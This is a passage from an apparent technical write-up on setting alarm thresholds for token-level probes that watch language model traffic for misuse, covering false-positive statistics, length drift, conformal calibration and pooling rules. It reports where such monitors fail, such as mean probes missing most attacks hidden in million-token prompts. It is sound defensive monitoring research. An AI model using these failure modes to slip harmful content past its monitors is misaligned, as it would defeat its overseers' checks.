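The extremal index describes dependence within one series, but benign texts also differ from each other. Suppose 2% of benign texts discuss pesticide chemistry, and the probe flags 5% of the tokens in those texts and none in any others. The token-level rate is $0.02\times0.05=0.1\%$, as before. A pesticide text of 1,000 tokens has about 50 flagged tokens and is almost certain to raise an alarm, while other texts never do, so $R$ is 2%.

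| | Independent tokens | Runs of ten | 5% of tokens in 2% of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level rate | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Sequence-level rate, 100 tokens | 9.5% | 1% | 2% |
| Sequence-level rate, 1,000 tokens | 63% | 9.5% | 2% |
| Sequence-level rate, 10,000 tokens | over 99.9% | 63% | 2% |
| Flagged tokens per text with an alarm, 1,000 tokens | 1.6 | 10.5 | 50 |
| Token-level rate needed for a 1% sequence-level rate, 1,000 tokens | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.0014% |

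At 1,000 tokens, the same token-level false-positive rate gives the three monitors sequence-level rates of 63%, 9.5% and 2%. Longer texts greatly increase the first two rates but do not affect the third.

In the last row, the pesticide monitor starts with the lowest sequence-level rate of the three, yet its token-level rate must be almost as low as the rate required for independent tokens. To cut the sequence-level rate from 2% to 1%, half of the pesticide texts must stop raising alarms. If tokens within those texts are independent, the share of tokens flagged there must fall from 5% to 0.07%.

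In general, let $A$ be the share of tokens that the probe would flag in a given text, varying from text to text with mean $a$. If tokens are independent within each text, then

$$R=\mathbb{E}\big[1-(1-A)^n\big]\;\le\;1-(1-a)^n,$$

because $1-(1-A)^n$ rises ever more slowly as $A$ grows. Differences between texts therefore can't push $R$ above the value for independent tokens. The alarms do fall on the same people, though: a pesticide chemist would trigger one in nearly every conversation, and the overall rate of 2% hides this. Gao has a small example from tests of a text-based monitor, whose only two false alarms both came from tasks in the messaging app Slack. That made the false-positive rate 14% on Slack tasks and 2.7% overall, although two alarms are too few to establish a pattern.

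### Why average correlation is a poor guide

The correlation between token scores is a poor summary of their dependence, because it measures how scores move together over their whole range, while false alarms depend only on the top 0.1% or so of scores.

Suppose benign scores follow a first-order autoregressive model, with a normal distribution and a correlation of 0.9 between consecutive scores. If a token is in the top 10% of scores, the next token is too with probability 69%. For the top 0.1% the probability is 44%, and for the top 0.001% it is 30%. This probability falls to zero as the threshold rises, so the extremal index is 1 for any correlation below 1. In the model of fading jumps with $\alpha=0.9$, the corresponding probability stays near 90% however high the threshold. *The extremogram* (2010) describes a similar contrast between two standard models of financial returns, with extreme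 values clustering in GARCH models but not in stochastic-volatility models, although both produce calm and turbulent periods.

Geneticists have measured how far off a correlation-based estimate can be. A genome-wide association study tests hundreds of thousands of genetic markers for a link with a disease, and reports a false positive if any marker passes the threshold by chance. Neighbouring markers tend to be inherited together, so the tests are correlated, much like neighbouring tokens. In *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008) took people from two control groups, randomly relabelled half of them as cases, and recorded the smallest p-values, repeating this 10,000 times. The 359,491 markers behaved like 227,838 independent tests, but an estimate from the correlation matrix gave 33,279, about a seventh as many. A threshold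 based on that estimate would let through too many false positives.

Correlation can mislead in the other direction too. *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* lists several such estimates, one of which is

$$k_{\text{eff}}=1+(k-1)\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\lambda)}{k}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ stands for the eigenvalues of the $k\times k$ correlation matrix. If every pair has the same correlation $r$, this reduces to $1+(k-1)(1-r^2)$. In the pesticide example, any two tokens' flags (1 if the token is flagged, 0 if not) have a correlation of only 0.049, so the formula counts the 1,000 tokens as 998 independent ones. The actual sequence-level rate of 2% is what 20 independent tokens would give.

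### Estimating the effective number of tokens

The effective number of tokens is the number of independent tokens that would give the sequence-level rate a developer actually sees:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\ln(1-R)}{\ln(1-a)}.$$

For 1,000-token texts, the effective number of independent tokens is 1,000, 100 and 20 in the table's three columns. To estimate it, a developer runs the probe on held-out benign texts of similar length and counts the share of tokens and the share of texts that score above $\tau$. With enough such texts, the developer can skip the conversion and set the threshold on whole sequences. The estimate is still useful for checking how badly independence fails and for making cautious guesses about slightly longer or shorter texts.

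Dudbridge and Gusnanto's method uses all thresholds at once, and it carries over to probes. For each benign text, take the highest token score and find $p$, the share of all benign tokens that score at least as high. If the text behaves like $n_E$ independent tokens, then

$$P(p\le x)=1-(1-x)^{n_E},$$

which is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and $n_E$ and has a mean of $1/(n_E+1)$. An average $p$ of 0.01 would suggest 99 effective tokens. The developer can also fit both parameters freely. If the first comes out far from 1, no single effective number describes the data.

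In the genetic data, the first parameter was 0.97 and the fitted number of tests was 216,457, close to the 227,838 derived from the threshold Dudbridge and Gusnanto cared about. A later analysis, *Independent test assessment using the extreme value distribution theory*, reduced 6.5 million tests to about 947,000 in the same way, also with a good fit. However, Dudbridge and Gusnanto warn that an earlier dataset clearly departed from the model, and they take this as a sign that the fit gets worse when markers are denser. Tokens share much of their context, so probe developers should check the fit.

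Another approach estimates $\theta$ from the flagged tokens inside each text. The runs estimator, which *Some variations on the extremal index* (2021) reviews, puts two flagged tokens in different clusters if at least $l$ unflagged tokens separate them. It then estimates $\theta$ as the number of clusters divided by the number of flagged tokens. This is attractive when benign data are scarce, because a few long texts can supply many clusters, but it ignores differences between texts. In the pesticide example with $l=5$, it would give a $\theta$ of about 0.77 and predict a sequence-level rate of 54%, when the true rate is 2%.

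To check whether a minority of texts is producing a probe's false alarms, one can slide a window of 100 tokens along long benign texts, measure the share of windows that contain a flagged token, and repeat with windows of 1,000 and 10,000 tokens. If the share stops growing while it is still small, the false alarms are coming from a minority of texts. *A Sliding Blocks Estimator for the Extremal Index* (Robert, Segers and Ferro, 2008) compares estimators that slide a block along a series in this way with estimators that cut the series into separate blocks.

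### Why the effective number changes with the threshold

An effective number that is right at one threshold can be badly wrong at another. In the pesticide example, it is 20 when the token-level rate is 0.1%, but 725 at the stricter threshold that lowers the token-level rate to 0.0014% and the sequence-level rate to 1%. At the looser threshold, one pesticide text has dozens of flagged tokens, which count as a single alarm. At the stricter one, a pesticide text usually has at most one flagged token, so each flagged token counts nearly as much as an independent one.

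Suppose a developer estimates that the sequence-level false-positive rate is 20 times the token-level rate, and uses that ratio to pick a threshold for a 1% sequence-level rate. The developer then sets the token-level rate to 0.05%, half its current value. The probe now flags 2.5% of the tokens in pesticide texts instead of 5%, but it still flags at least one token in every pesticide text, so the sequence-level rate stays at 2%.

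Dudbridge and Gusnanto also say that the effective number, if it exists, depends on the significance threshold. Particle physicists have the same difficulty when they search a range of masses for a new particle, since a chance bump anywhere in the range looks like a discovery. They call this the look-elsewhere effect and measure it by the trial factor, which is the probability of such a bump anywhere in the range divided by its probability at one particular mass. For a probe, the equivalent is $R/a$. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) puts the factor at about 100 for the ATLAS experiment's discovery of the Higgs boson, where accounting for the whole range raised the probability from $1.7\times10^{-9}$ to $1.7\times10^{-7}$. According to *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics* (2010), the factor grows roughly in proportion to the significance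 level, so it can change even when the search range stays the same.

That work also bounds the overall probability by counting upcrossings, the points at which a curve rises through the threshold. A text that raises an alarm either starts above the threshold or crosses it from below at some point, so under any dependence

$$R\;\le\;P(\text{first token flagged})+\mathbb{E}[\text{number of upcrossings}].$$

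For runs of ten this gives about 10%, which is much closer to the true 9.5% than the upper limit of 100% from $na$. For the pesticide texts it gives 95%, because the flagged tokens are scattered and most are separate upcrossings. The physicists count upcrossings at a low threshold, where they are common, and extrapolate to a high one with a formula for the statistic they use. Probe scores have no known distribution that would give such a formula, so a developer has to count at the threshold the monitor will use.

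### Texts of different lengths

Real traffic mixes short and long texts. With independent tokens and $N$ benign texts of lengths $T_1,\dots,T_N$,

$$R=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-a)^{T_i}\right].$$

De Negri and colleagues solve this equation to set their random baseline. Putting the mean length into the simple formula overestimates the sequence-level rate, because that rate levels off as texts get longer. For example, if half the texts have 100 tokens and half have 1,900, the mean is 1,000. At $a=0.1\%$, the rates for the two lengths are 9.5% and 85%, which average 47%, while the formula gives 63% for the mean length.

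Using the mean length works well at strict thresholds, because $R$ is then almost proportional to length. With $a=0.001\%$, the same mixture has a per-sequence rate of 0.99%. But the rate is 0.1% for the short texts and 1.9% for the long ones, so people who write long texts get 19 times as many false alarms per text.

A threshold can also miss its target false-positive rate because response lengths change. De Negri and colleagues' random baseline isolates this effect, since length is the only property of the text that affects it. For the Apertus model, the baseline raised an alarm on 5.0% of healthy responses to prompts from the original sources and 3.7% of those to prompts from two new sources. The drop was smaller for the other two models. The trained probes' alarm rate fell from around 5% to below 1% on the same new sources, much more than length can explain, so the token scores must have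 changed too.

The formula also assumes that $a$ is the same at every position. De Negri and colleagues found that all of their probes flagged a larger share of tokens in healthy responses the longer the response ran. With a separate rate $a_t$ for each position, the formula for runs becomes $R\approx1-\exp\!\big(-\theta\sum_t a_t\big)$. A developer who measures $a$ on the first few hundred tokens and applies it to thousands will underestimate $R$.

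### Šidák and Bonferroni corrections

Statisticians have two standard corrections for choosing a per-test rate that keeps the overall rate within a budget $\beta$:

$$a_{\text{Šidák}}=1-(1-\beta)^{1/n},\qquad a_{\text{Bonferroni}}=\frac{\beta}{n}.$$

The Šidák correction inverts the formula for independent tokens, so it is exact when tokens are independent, stricter than necessary when they tend to be flagged together, and too loose when a flag on one token makes flags on others less likely. The Bonferroni correction follows from the upper limit $R\le na$, so it is valid under any dependence between tokens.

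The choice between the Šidák and Bonferroni corrections hardly matters for a monitor. With $n=1{,}000$ tokens and a per-sequence false-positive budget of 1%, Šidák gives a per-token rate of 0.001005% and Bonferroni gives 0.001%. At a budget of 5%, the Šidák rate is less than 3% higher. The difference is noticeable only at unacceptably high budgets, such as 50%, where the Šidák rate is 39% higher.

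Both corrections lose detection power unnecessarily when false alarms come in runs. With runs of ten, either one holds the sequence-level rate to 0.1% when the limit is 1%, so the token-level rate could be ten times higher. Suppose benign token scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a harmful text has a single harmful token whose score is normally distributed with mean 4 and the same standard deviation. At a token-level rate of 0.001%, the threshold is 4.26 and the monitor catches 40% of such texts. At 0.01%, the threshold is 3.72 and it catches 61%. The loss shrinks if a harmful text has many harmful tokens with fairly independent scores, since only one of them has to exceed the threshold.

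In the pesticide example, the amount the corrections waste depends on the false-positive budget. With a budget of 1%, Bonferroni gives a sequence-level rate of 0.8%, close to the developer's target. With a budget of 2%, the developer could keep the original token-level rate of 0.1%, but Bonferroni would require 0.002%, which is fifty times stricter.

A streaming monitor also doesn't know $n$ in advance. Dividing $\beta$ by the longest length it might see is safe, but makes the threshold needlessly strict for short texts. Bonferroni's argument also works with a different rate at each position, as long as the rates add up to no more than $\beta$. Setting the rate at token $t$ to $a_t=\beta/(t(t+1))$ satisfies this for a text of any length. But with $\beta$ at 1%, the rate at the thousandth token is one in 100 million, so the monitor would miss most harmful content that appears late in a conversation.

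## Correcting a threshold on an averaged score for length

A monitor that raises an alarm on any high-scoring token gives more false alarms as benign texts get longer. A monitor that averages the token scores usually has the opposite problem, because the average over a short benign text is more likely to be high by chance than the average over a long one. A threshold chosen on long texts therefore tends to raise too many alarms on short ones. Averaging also hides a short harmful passage in a long text, which is why the mean probe of Kramár and colleagues missed 99% of the attacks placed in very long prompts.

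### How the spread of an average shrinks

Suppose that benign token scores have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and that any two tokens in the same text have correlation $r$. The variance of a sum adds up the $n$ variances and the $n(n-1)$ covariances, so the average score $\bar s$ has

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s)=\frac{n\sigma^2+n(n-1)r\sigma^2}{n^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big[1+(n-1)r\big].$$

The number $r$ is the intraclass correlation. If tokens are independent, $r=0$ and the standard deviation is $\sigma/\sqrt n$, so an average over 100 tokens has a tenth of the standard deviation of a single token. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, the ratio of the variance to what it would be if tokens were independent. Statisticians mostly use it for surveys and trials that recruit people in groups. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*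 calculates it for groups of 20 with an intraclass correlation of 0.05. The design effect is 1.95, so the trial needs almost twice as many people. With the same correlation, the design effect for a text of 1,000 tokens is 51.

Dividing $n$ by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent tokens whose average would vary as much:

$$n_{\text{mean}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

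With $r=0.05$, 1,000 tokens are equivalent to about 20 independent ones, and no text can be equivalent to more than $1/r=20$. This effective number differs from the one for an any-token alarm, which depends on how the highest scores cluster and changes with the threshold.

The limit is easier to see if we write the variance as $A+B/n$, with $A=r\sigma^2$ and $B=(1-r)\sigma^2$. $B$ is the variance among tokens within a text, and its contribution shrinks as we average more tokens. $A$ is the variance between texts. For example, a probe for chemical weapons will score an article on pesticides higher overall than a recipe. Averaging more tokens of the same article doesn't reduce $A$.

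Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured an extreme case of correlated errors. They asked 15 language models to estimate quantities such as those in physics-contest puzzles, many times per question, and split each model's error into a part shared by all its answers to a question and a part that varied between answers. The median intraclass correlation was 0.906, so 30 answers were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, whereas averaging unbiased and independent answers would have reduced it by at least 74%. Token scores are surely less correlated than that, but their correlation has to be measured for each probe and each kind of traffic.

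The same limit applies to the data used for calibration. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, discuss a trial with 20 midwifery teams in each arm. With an intraclass correlation of 0.07, no number of mothers per team would give the trial 80% power to detect a rise in breastfeeding from 40% to 50%. Similarly, a developer with 20 very long benign texts can't make up for having so few by using more tokens from each.

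Correlation between neighbouring tokens is less of an obstacle, because it fades with distance. If consecutive scores have correlation $r_1$ and the correlation shrinks by that factor with each further step, the average over a long text varies like an average of $\eta n$ independent tokens, where

$$\eta=\frac{1-r_1}{1+r_1}.$$

For $r_1=0.9$ this is about 0.053, so 1,000 tokens count as about 53 independent ones. The spread is larger than for independent tokens, but it still falls toward zero as $1/\sqrt n$. To see which kind of correlation dominates, a developer can compute the variance of average scores on benign sequences at several lengths and plot it against $1/n$. The points should fall near a straight line at long lengths, and the line's value at $1/n=0$ estimates $A$.

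### How a fixed threshold drifts

Detectors of AI-generated text often average a score over tokens, as mean probes do. In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Janga and Zhan (2026) work out what happens when such a detector uses a threshold that was set on text of a different length.

Suppose that we choose the threshold on benign texts of $n_0$ tokens, and place it $z$ standard deviations above the mean to get the false-positive rate we want. Then $\tau=\mu+z\sigma/\sqrt{\eta n_0}$. At length $n$ the standard deviation is $\sigma/\sqrt{\eta n}$, so the same threshold is now $z\sqrt{n/n_0}$ standard deviations above the mean. If the averages are roughly normal, the false-positive rate becomes

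$$R(n)=1-\Phi\!\left(z\sqrt{n/n_0}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A rate of 1% needs $z=2.326$. At half the length, the threshold is only 1.645 standard deviations above the mean and the rate is 5.0%. At a quarter of the length the rate is 12.2%. At twice the length it is 0.05%, and the monitor is much stricter than it needs to be.

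The ratio $\eta$ cancels, so correlation between neighbours makes no difference as long as both lengths are much greater than the distance over which it fades. Differences between texts do matter. With them, the threshold at length $n$ is

$$z\sqrt{\frac{A+B/n_0}{A+B/n}}$$

standard deviations above the mean. The table gives the false-positive rates for a threshold that gives 1% on averages of 100 tokens, assuming normal scores with the same mean at every length.

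| Intraclass correlation | 100 tokens | 25 tokens | 10 tokens | 1 token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 12.2% | 23.1% | 40.8% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 7.0% | 16.0% | 37.1% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.9% | 3.9% | 22.1% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 4.9% |

The last column applies to a developer who calibrates a mean probe on 100-token texts and then uses its threshold on single tokens. If tokens are independent, the threshold is only 0.23 standard deviations above the mean token score, and 41% of benign tokens exceed it.

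Differences between texts reduce the 41% because they widen the spread of the 100-token averages, so the developer has to start with a higher threshold, which fewer single tokens exceed. Correlation between neighbouring tokens has a similar effect, since one token is too short for $\eta$ to apply. With $r_1=0.9$ and no differences between texts, about 17% of single tokens exceed the threshold. Even the smallest figures in the column are far too high for a monitor that checks every token.

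Applying a token threshold to averaged scores causes missed detections instead. Suppose that tokens are independent and that tokens in harmful texts score, on average, two standard deviations higher than benign tokens. A threshold that 1% of benign tokens exceed is 2.33 standard deviations above the benign mean, and 37% of harmful tokens exceed it. But the average scores of 100-token harmful texts have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, in the same units, so only about 0.06% of those texts exceed the threshold. A threshold of 0.23 would give the same 1% false-positive rate on averages and detect nearly all the harmful texts.

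### What happened with real detectors

Janga and Zhan tested these formulas on three detectors, using human-written passages from Wikipedia, news articles and Amazon reviews, and machine-written passages from two open-weight models. They cut every passage to its first 10, 20, 30, 50, 100 or 200 tokens. Two of the three are the log-likelihood detector, which averages how well the language model GPT-2 predicts each token, and Binoculars, which compares how well two versions of another model predict the text. Janga and Zhan set each detector's threshold to give a 5% false-positive rate at 200 tokens, then applied it to held-out human passages of every length.

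| Tokens | Binoculars | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.4% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 24.0% | 1.3% |
| 30 | 21.9% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 16.7% | 3.5% |
| 100 | 19.1% | 3.4% |
| 200 | 6.8% | 5.8% |

The two detectors drifted in opposite directions. For Binoculars, human text has the same mean score at every length, so the simple formula applies. It gives 36% at 10 tokens, somewhat above the measured 29.4%, but 12% at 100 tokens, below the measured 19%. A change in the data may partly explain the mismatch. Few news articles had at least 200 tokens, so news made up only 2.5% of the human passages at that length but a third at the others.

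For the log-likelihood detector, the human mean falls from −3.46 at 200 tokens to −5.48 at 10, probably because the first few words of a text are hard to predict without context. The drift formula then needs a second term:

$$R(n)=1-\Phi\!\left(z\sqrt{\frac{n}{n_0}}+\sqrt{\eta n}\;\frac{\mu(n_0)-\mu(n)}{\sigma}\right).$$

Human scores vary more at short lengths, with a standard deviation of 1.37 at 10 tokens against 0.42 at 200. But their mean is also so much lower that the threshold is still about two standard deviations above it. Using the fitted means and spreads, Janga and Zhan predicted that about 2.5% of human scores would exceed the threshold, and they measured 1.0%.

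A probe could behave like either detector. Its mean score on benign text may well depend on position, since De Negri and colleagues found that their probes flagged a growing share of tokens as healthy responses went on. A developer who assumes a constant mean could therefore correct a threshold in the wrong direction. For the log-likelihood detector, raising the threshold on short texts, as the simple formula recommends, would have lowered a false-positive rate that was already only 1% and needlessly lost detections.

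### A separate threshold for each range of lengths

Since both the mean and the spread can change with length, measuring the benign scores at each length is safer than correcting one threshold by formula. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2025) did this for AI-text detectors in *Reliably Bounding False Positives*. They sorted human-written texts into length bins, 100 tokens wide by default, and set a threshold for each bin. Janga and Zhan use the same method with narrower bins at short lengths.

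Their thresholds are conformal, which means that they depend only on how a new text ranks among known benign ones. For each bin, the developer keeps $m$ benign texts that played no part in training. A new text with score $s$ gets

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of the } m \text{ texts that score at least } s}{m+1},$$

and the monitor raises an alarm if $p$ is no greater than the target rate. With 999 benign texts and a target of 1%, the new text has to rank in the top 10 of the 1,000.

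If the new text is benign and comes from the same source as the other 999, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has a 1% chance of landing in the top 10. This holds as long as the new text and the calibration texts are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable, even if the scores aren't normal or the tokens aren't independent. In Janga and Zhan's tests, the average false-positive rate over 300 random splits of the data was between 4.93% and 5.02% for every detector and length, against a target of 5%. A normal curve fitted to the Binoculars scores gave rates between 1.1% and 3.2%, because the scores are skewed.

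The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, but a developer has only one. In a simulation with a target of 1%, the actual false-alarm rate with calibration sets of 100 texts ranged from 0.02% to 3.71% in the central 95% of cases. With 1,000 texts the range was 0.52% to 1.78%, and with 2,000 it was 0.64% to 1.37%. With fewer than 99 texts, no score is high enough to justify an alarm at a 1% target.

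A bin's false-positive rate is also an average over kinds of text that can score very differently. At 50 tokens, the log-likelihood threshold flagged 13.2% of the Wikipedia passages but only 0.8% of the news. Length varies within a bin too. When Janga and Zhan pooled all passages of 10 to 100 tokens under one threshold, Binoculars had a false-positive rate of 10.6% at 10 tokens and 1.4% at 100.

Bins of equal width are impractical for monitors that read very long prompts. Covering lengths up to a million tokens with bins 100 tokens wide would take 10,000 bins, and setting a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate in each would take about a million benign texts in total. Because drift depends on the ratio of two lengths, it works better to make each bin's upper limit twice its lower limit. Fourteen bins then cover lengths from 100 tokens to a million, although the false-positive rate will still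 differ somewhat between the short and long ends of a bin.

A separate threshold for each length is not enough for a streaming monitor that compares the running average with the threshold after every token. Each comparison has a 1% false-positive rate, but a long response goes through thousands of comparisons, so the chance of at least one false positive can exceed 1%. The conformal argument covers only one comparison per text, so the developer would have to calibrate on the highest excess over the threshold that each benign response's running average reaches at any point.

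### When a text is too short to judge

A correct threshold doesn't make a short text easy to classify. Let $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ describe the token scores of benign text, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ those of positive text. At length $n$, the threshold is $z\sigma_0/\sqrt{\eta n}$ above $\mu_0$. To catch a given share of positive texts, the threshold must also be at least $z'\sigma_1/\sqrt{\eta n}$ below $\mu_1$, where $z'$ is 0.84 for a share of 80%. The gap between the means has to cover both distances, which gives Janga and Zhan's minimum length:

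$$n^*=\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\frac{z\sigma_0+z'\sigma_1}{\mu_1-\mu_0}\right)^2.$$

Halving the gap between the means quadruples the length needed. In the simulation, the gap was a quarter of a standard deviation and $\eta$ was 0.54. For these values, the formula gives a length of 298 tokens to catch 80% of positives at a 1% false-positive rate. Among the lengths tried, 300 tokens was the first at which the simulated detector reached 80%.

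The formula is only a rough guide on real text, because the gap and the spread both change with length. For 80% detection at a 5% false-positive rate, it gives about 1,100 tokens when applied to the log-likelihood scores at 200 tokens, but about 6,000 when applied to the scores at 10. The best of the three detectors, Binoculars, caught 59% at 200 tokens and about 11% at 10.

The formula also assumes that averaging can remove all the noise. If texts differ from one another, averaging over more tokens may never be enough. Suppose again that the gap is a quarter of a standard deviation, but the intraclass correlation is 0.1 in both classes. The averages then keep a standard deviation of at least 0.32 however long the texts are, and the monitor can catch at most about 6% of positives at a 1% false-positive rate.

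Janga and Zhan suggest that a detector should give no verdict at lengths where it catches too few positives. They estimate the detection rate in each length bin from known positives, and withhold all verdicts in a bin if the upper end of the rate's confidence interval is below a chosen minimum. The false-positive guarantee still holds because this decision doesn't depend on the new text's score. A safety monitor can't simply withhold verdicts, but its developer could send texts in those bins to a classifier that uses more compute.

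### How many positive tokens an average needs

So far, every token in a positive text has had a higher score. Often only a few do. Suppose that $k$ of the $n$ tokens are positive and that each scores $\delta$ higher than a benign token on average, which raises the average score by $k\delta/n$. If the threshold is a distance $d$ above the benign mean, the monitor catches the text about half the time when $k\delta/n=d$, so it needs

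$$k=\frac{d\,n}{\delta}$$

positive tokens. With a fixed threshold, $d$ is constant and $k$ grows in proportion to $n$. If the developer resets the threshold for each length and tokens are independent, then $d=z\sigma/\sqrt n$ and

$$k=\frac{z\sigma}{\delta}\sqrt n,$$

which grows only as the square root of the length.

Take a false-positive rate of 1% at 100 tokens, and positive tokens that score 4.65 standard deviations above benign ones.

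| Positive tokens needed | Text of 100 tokens | Text of 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold, independent tokens | 5 | 50,000 |
| Threshold reset for length, independent tokens | 5 | 500 |
| Threshold reset for length, intraclass correlation 0.01 | 7 | 50,000 |

A text of a million tokens therefore needs 50,000 positive tokens to be flagged under a fixed threshold, but only 500 if the developer resets the threshold for that length. Resetting it detects more texts because the fixed threshold is more than 200 standard deviations above the benign mean at a million tokens, which keeps the false-positive rate far below what the developer allows.

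Almost all of this gain disappears if benign texts differ even slightly. With an intraclass correlation of 0.01, the spread of the averages stops shrinking after a few hundred tokens, so $d$ levels off and $k$ again grows in proportion to length. Correlation between neighbouring tokens does less harm, because $k$ still grows with the square root of length. With $r_1=0.9$ and no differences between texts, the monitor needs about 2,200 positive tokens in a million-token text, instead of 500.

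The square root also appears in the statistics of weak signals. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, study which tests can detect that a few of $n$ independent normal scores have a raised mean. The sum of the scores fails when the increase is moderate and fewer than about $\sqrt n$ scores are raised, which is about 1,000 in a million tokens. The maximum does as well as any test when fewer than about $n^{1/4}$ are raised, or about 32 in a million. Between these numbers, both can be beaten by a test that compares the count of high scores with the count expected by chance, at many thresholds at once. These results are for very large $n$, so the exact numbers are only a rough guide.

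Watermark detection gives a measured example of this dilution in text. A watermark is a hidden statistical signal in a language model's choice of words, and the usual detectors add up the evidence for it over all tokens. *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) reports that one such detector caught 87.8% of watermarked 400-token texts at a 1% false-positive rate. Detection fell to 64.7% after 5% of the tokens were replaced with synonyms, and to 30.2% when the replaced 5% were instead the tokens with the strongest signal, so a small share of tokens had contributed much of the sum. Unlike probe scores, a watermark detector's token scores on human text are independent and have a known distribution, so a threshold reset for length follows the square-root rule.

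In the extreme case, a single token carries all the evidence. The probes in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compare a claim followed by "Yes" with the same claim followed by "No". The model's activations are identical until that last word. Averaging over all tokens would divide the only difference by the length of the text, so the probes read the last token instead.

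### Averaging probabilities and averaging logits

A plain mean, like the moving average, can be taken over logits or probabilities. The mean probes of McKenzie et al. and Kramár et al. average logits, then convert the result to a probability. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls averaging logits "logarithmic pooling" and averaging probabilities "linear pooling".

If nine of ten tokens have a logit of −6 and the tenth has a logit of +6, the mean logit is $(-54+6)/10=-4.8$, which corresponds to a probability of 0.8%. The tokens' individual probabilities are 0.25% for each of the nine and 99.75% for the tenth, and their mean is 10%.

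The two methods also respond to different tokens. If the tenth logit were +60, perhaps because of a strange symbol, the mean logit would be 0.6, which gives a probability of 65%, while the mean probability would stay at 10%. A probability can't exceed 1, so no token can add more than $1/n$ to the average. With the tenth logit back at its original value and the nine benign tokens at −2, the mean logit would give 23% and the mean probability would be 21%. Averaging logits is therefore much more sensitive to how negative the logits on ordinary words are, which has little to do with whether the text is harmful.

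The correct average depends on what the numbers mean. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) show in *Every pooling rule has its world* that averaging probabilities is right when they belong to alternative cases, only one of which applies. Picking one token at random meets this condition, so if token probabilities are calibrated, their mean is the expected share of positive tokens. In the example, about one token in ten is positive, but the probability that the text contains a positive token is above 99%. Averaging log-odds is right when, for instance, several reports repeat the same evidence. If each report provides independent evidence, the log-odds should be added instead, after allowing for the base rate. Tokens in a text share much of their context but aren't copies of each other, so neither averaging nor adding log-odds fits them exactly.

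Accuracy at a threshold of 50% may not show how the probabilities were combined. Tammet and colleagues combine two reports of 0.3 and 0.8 and get 0.55 by averaging probabilities, 0.57 by averaging log-odds, 0.63 by adding log-odds and 0.86 by noisy-or, all above the threshold. Even when each token's probability is perfectly calibrated, the average can be miscalibrated, as *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) proves.

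The drift formula is especially unreliable for averaged probabilities because token scores are far from normally distributed, with most benign tokens close to 0 and a few close to 1. Suppose that each benign token independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring near 1 and otherwise scores near 0, and that the alarm threshold on the average is 0.05. A one-token text exceeds the threshold 0.1% of the time. In a text of 19 tokens, one high token is enough to raise the average above 0.05, so the false-positive rate is 1.9%. A text of 21 tokens needs two high tokens, and the rate drops to about 0.02%.

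## Choosing a pooling rule from measured error rates

How badly long texts affect a real monitor's average or maximum score depends on how its token scores behave, which a developer can learn only by measuring. Several groups have trained probes under one pooling rule and scored them under another, or trained them on short texts and tested them on much longer ones.

### The moving-average probe

Cunningham and colleagues introduced the moving average to find requests for help with biological weapons inside long prompts. They kept the mean for training because it gives one vector per prompt and draws on every token. They took the highest value of the moving average only at test time.

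At their setting of $\alpha=0.5$, the current token gets half the weight, the one before it a quarter and the one before that an eighth. If token scores were independent, the smoothed score would have the same variance as a plain average of three tokens. Each alarm therefore depends on about three tokens, although the probe's weights come from averages over whole prompts. The smoothing gives some protection against stray words. A single token with probability 1 among tokens with probability 0 raises the average only to 0.5, and reaching 0.75 requires two in a row.

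The test set had about 6,500 harmful prompts. Roughly 2,500 of them came from red-teaming, in which people try to break a model's safeguards, and had drawn a harmful answer. Cunningham and colleagues compared the probes with language models of several sizes that they had fine-tuned as classifiers. The mean probe did worse than the smallest classifier, which uses about 0.6% as much compute as the model it guards. The moving-average probe did better than a classifier that uses 2% as much and worse than one that uses 9%. Both probes had the same training, so the moving-average probe's entire gain over the mean probe came from changing the pooling rule at test time.

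They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve for false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale. This metric emphasizes the low false-positive rates required of a deployed monitor, but like the ordinary AUROC, it can't show whether a threshold chosen on short prompts still works on long ones.

### Short training prompts and million-token tests

Kramár and colleagues measured this with probes that detect cyber misuse of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes on 3,175 prompts: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary benign prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns. They chose each probe's threshold on short prompts by minimising a weighted error that counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack.

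The long benign tests were 812 harmless coding requests, each padded with public code repositories until the prompt nearly reached Gemini's length limit. These prompts were over 900,000 tokens long on average. The long attacks had a harmful request before the code, after it, or just before the last repository. The table gives the share of benign prompts each probe flagged and the share of attacks it missed.

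| Pooling in training | Pooling in scoring | Short, false positives | Long, false positives | Short, misses | Long, misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Mean | Maximum of moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% |
| Attention | Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% |
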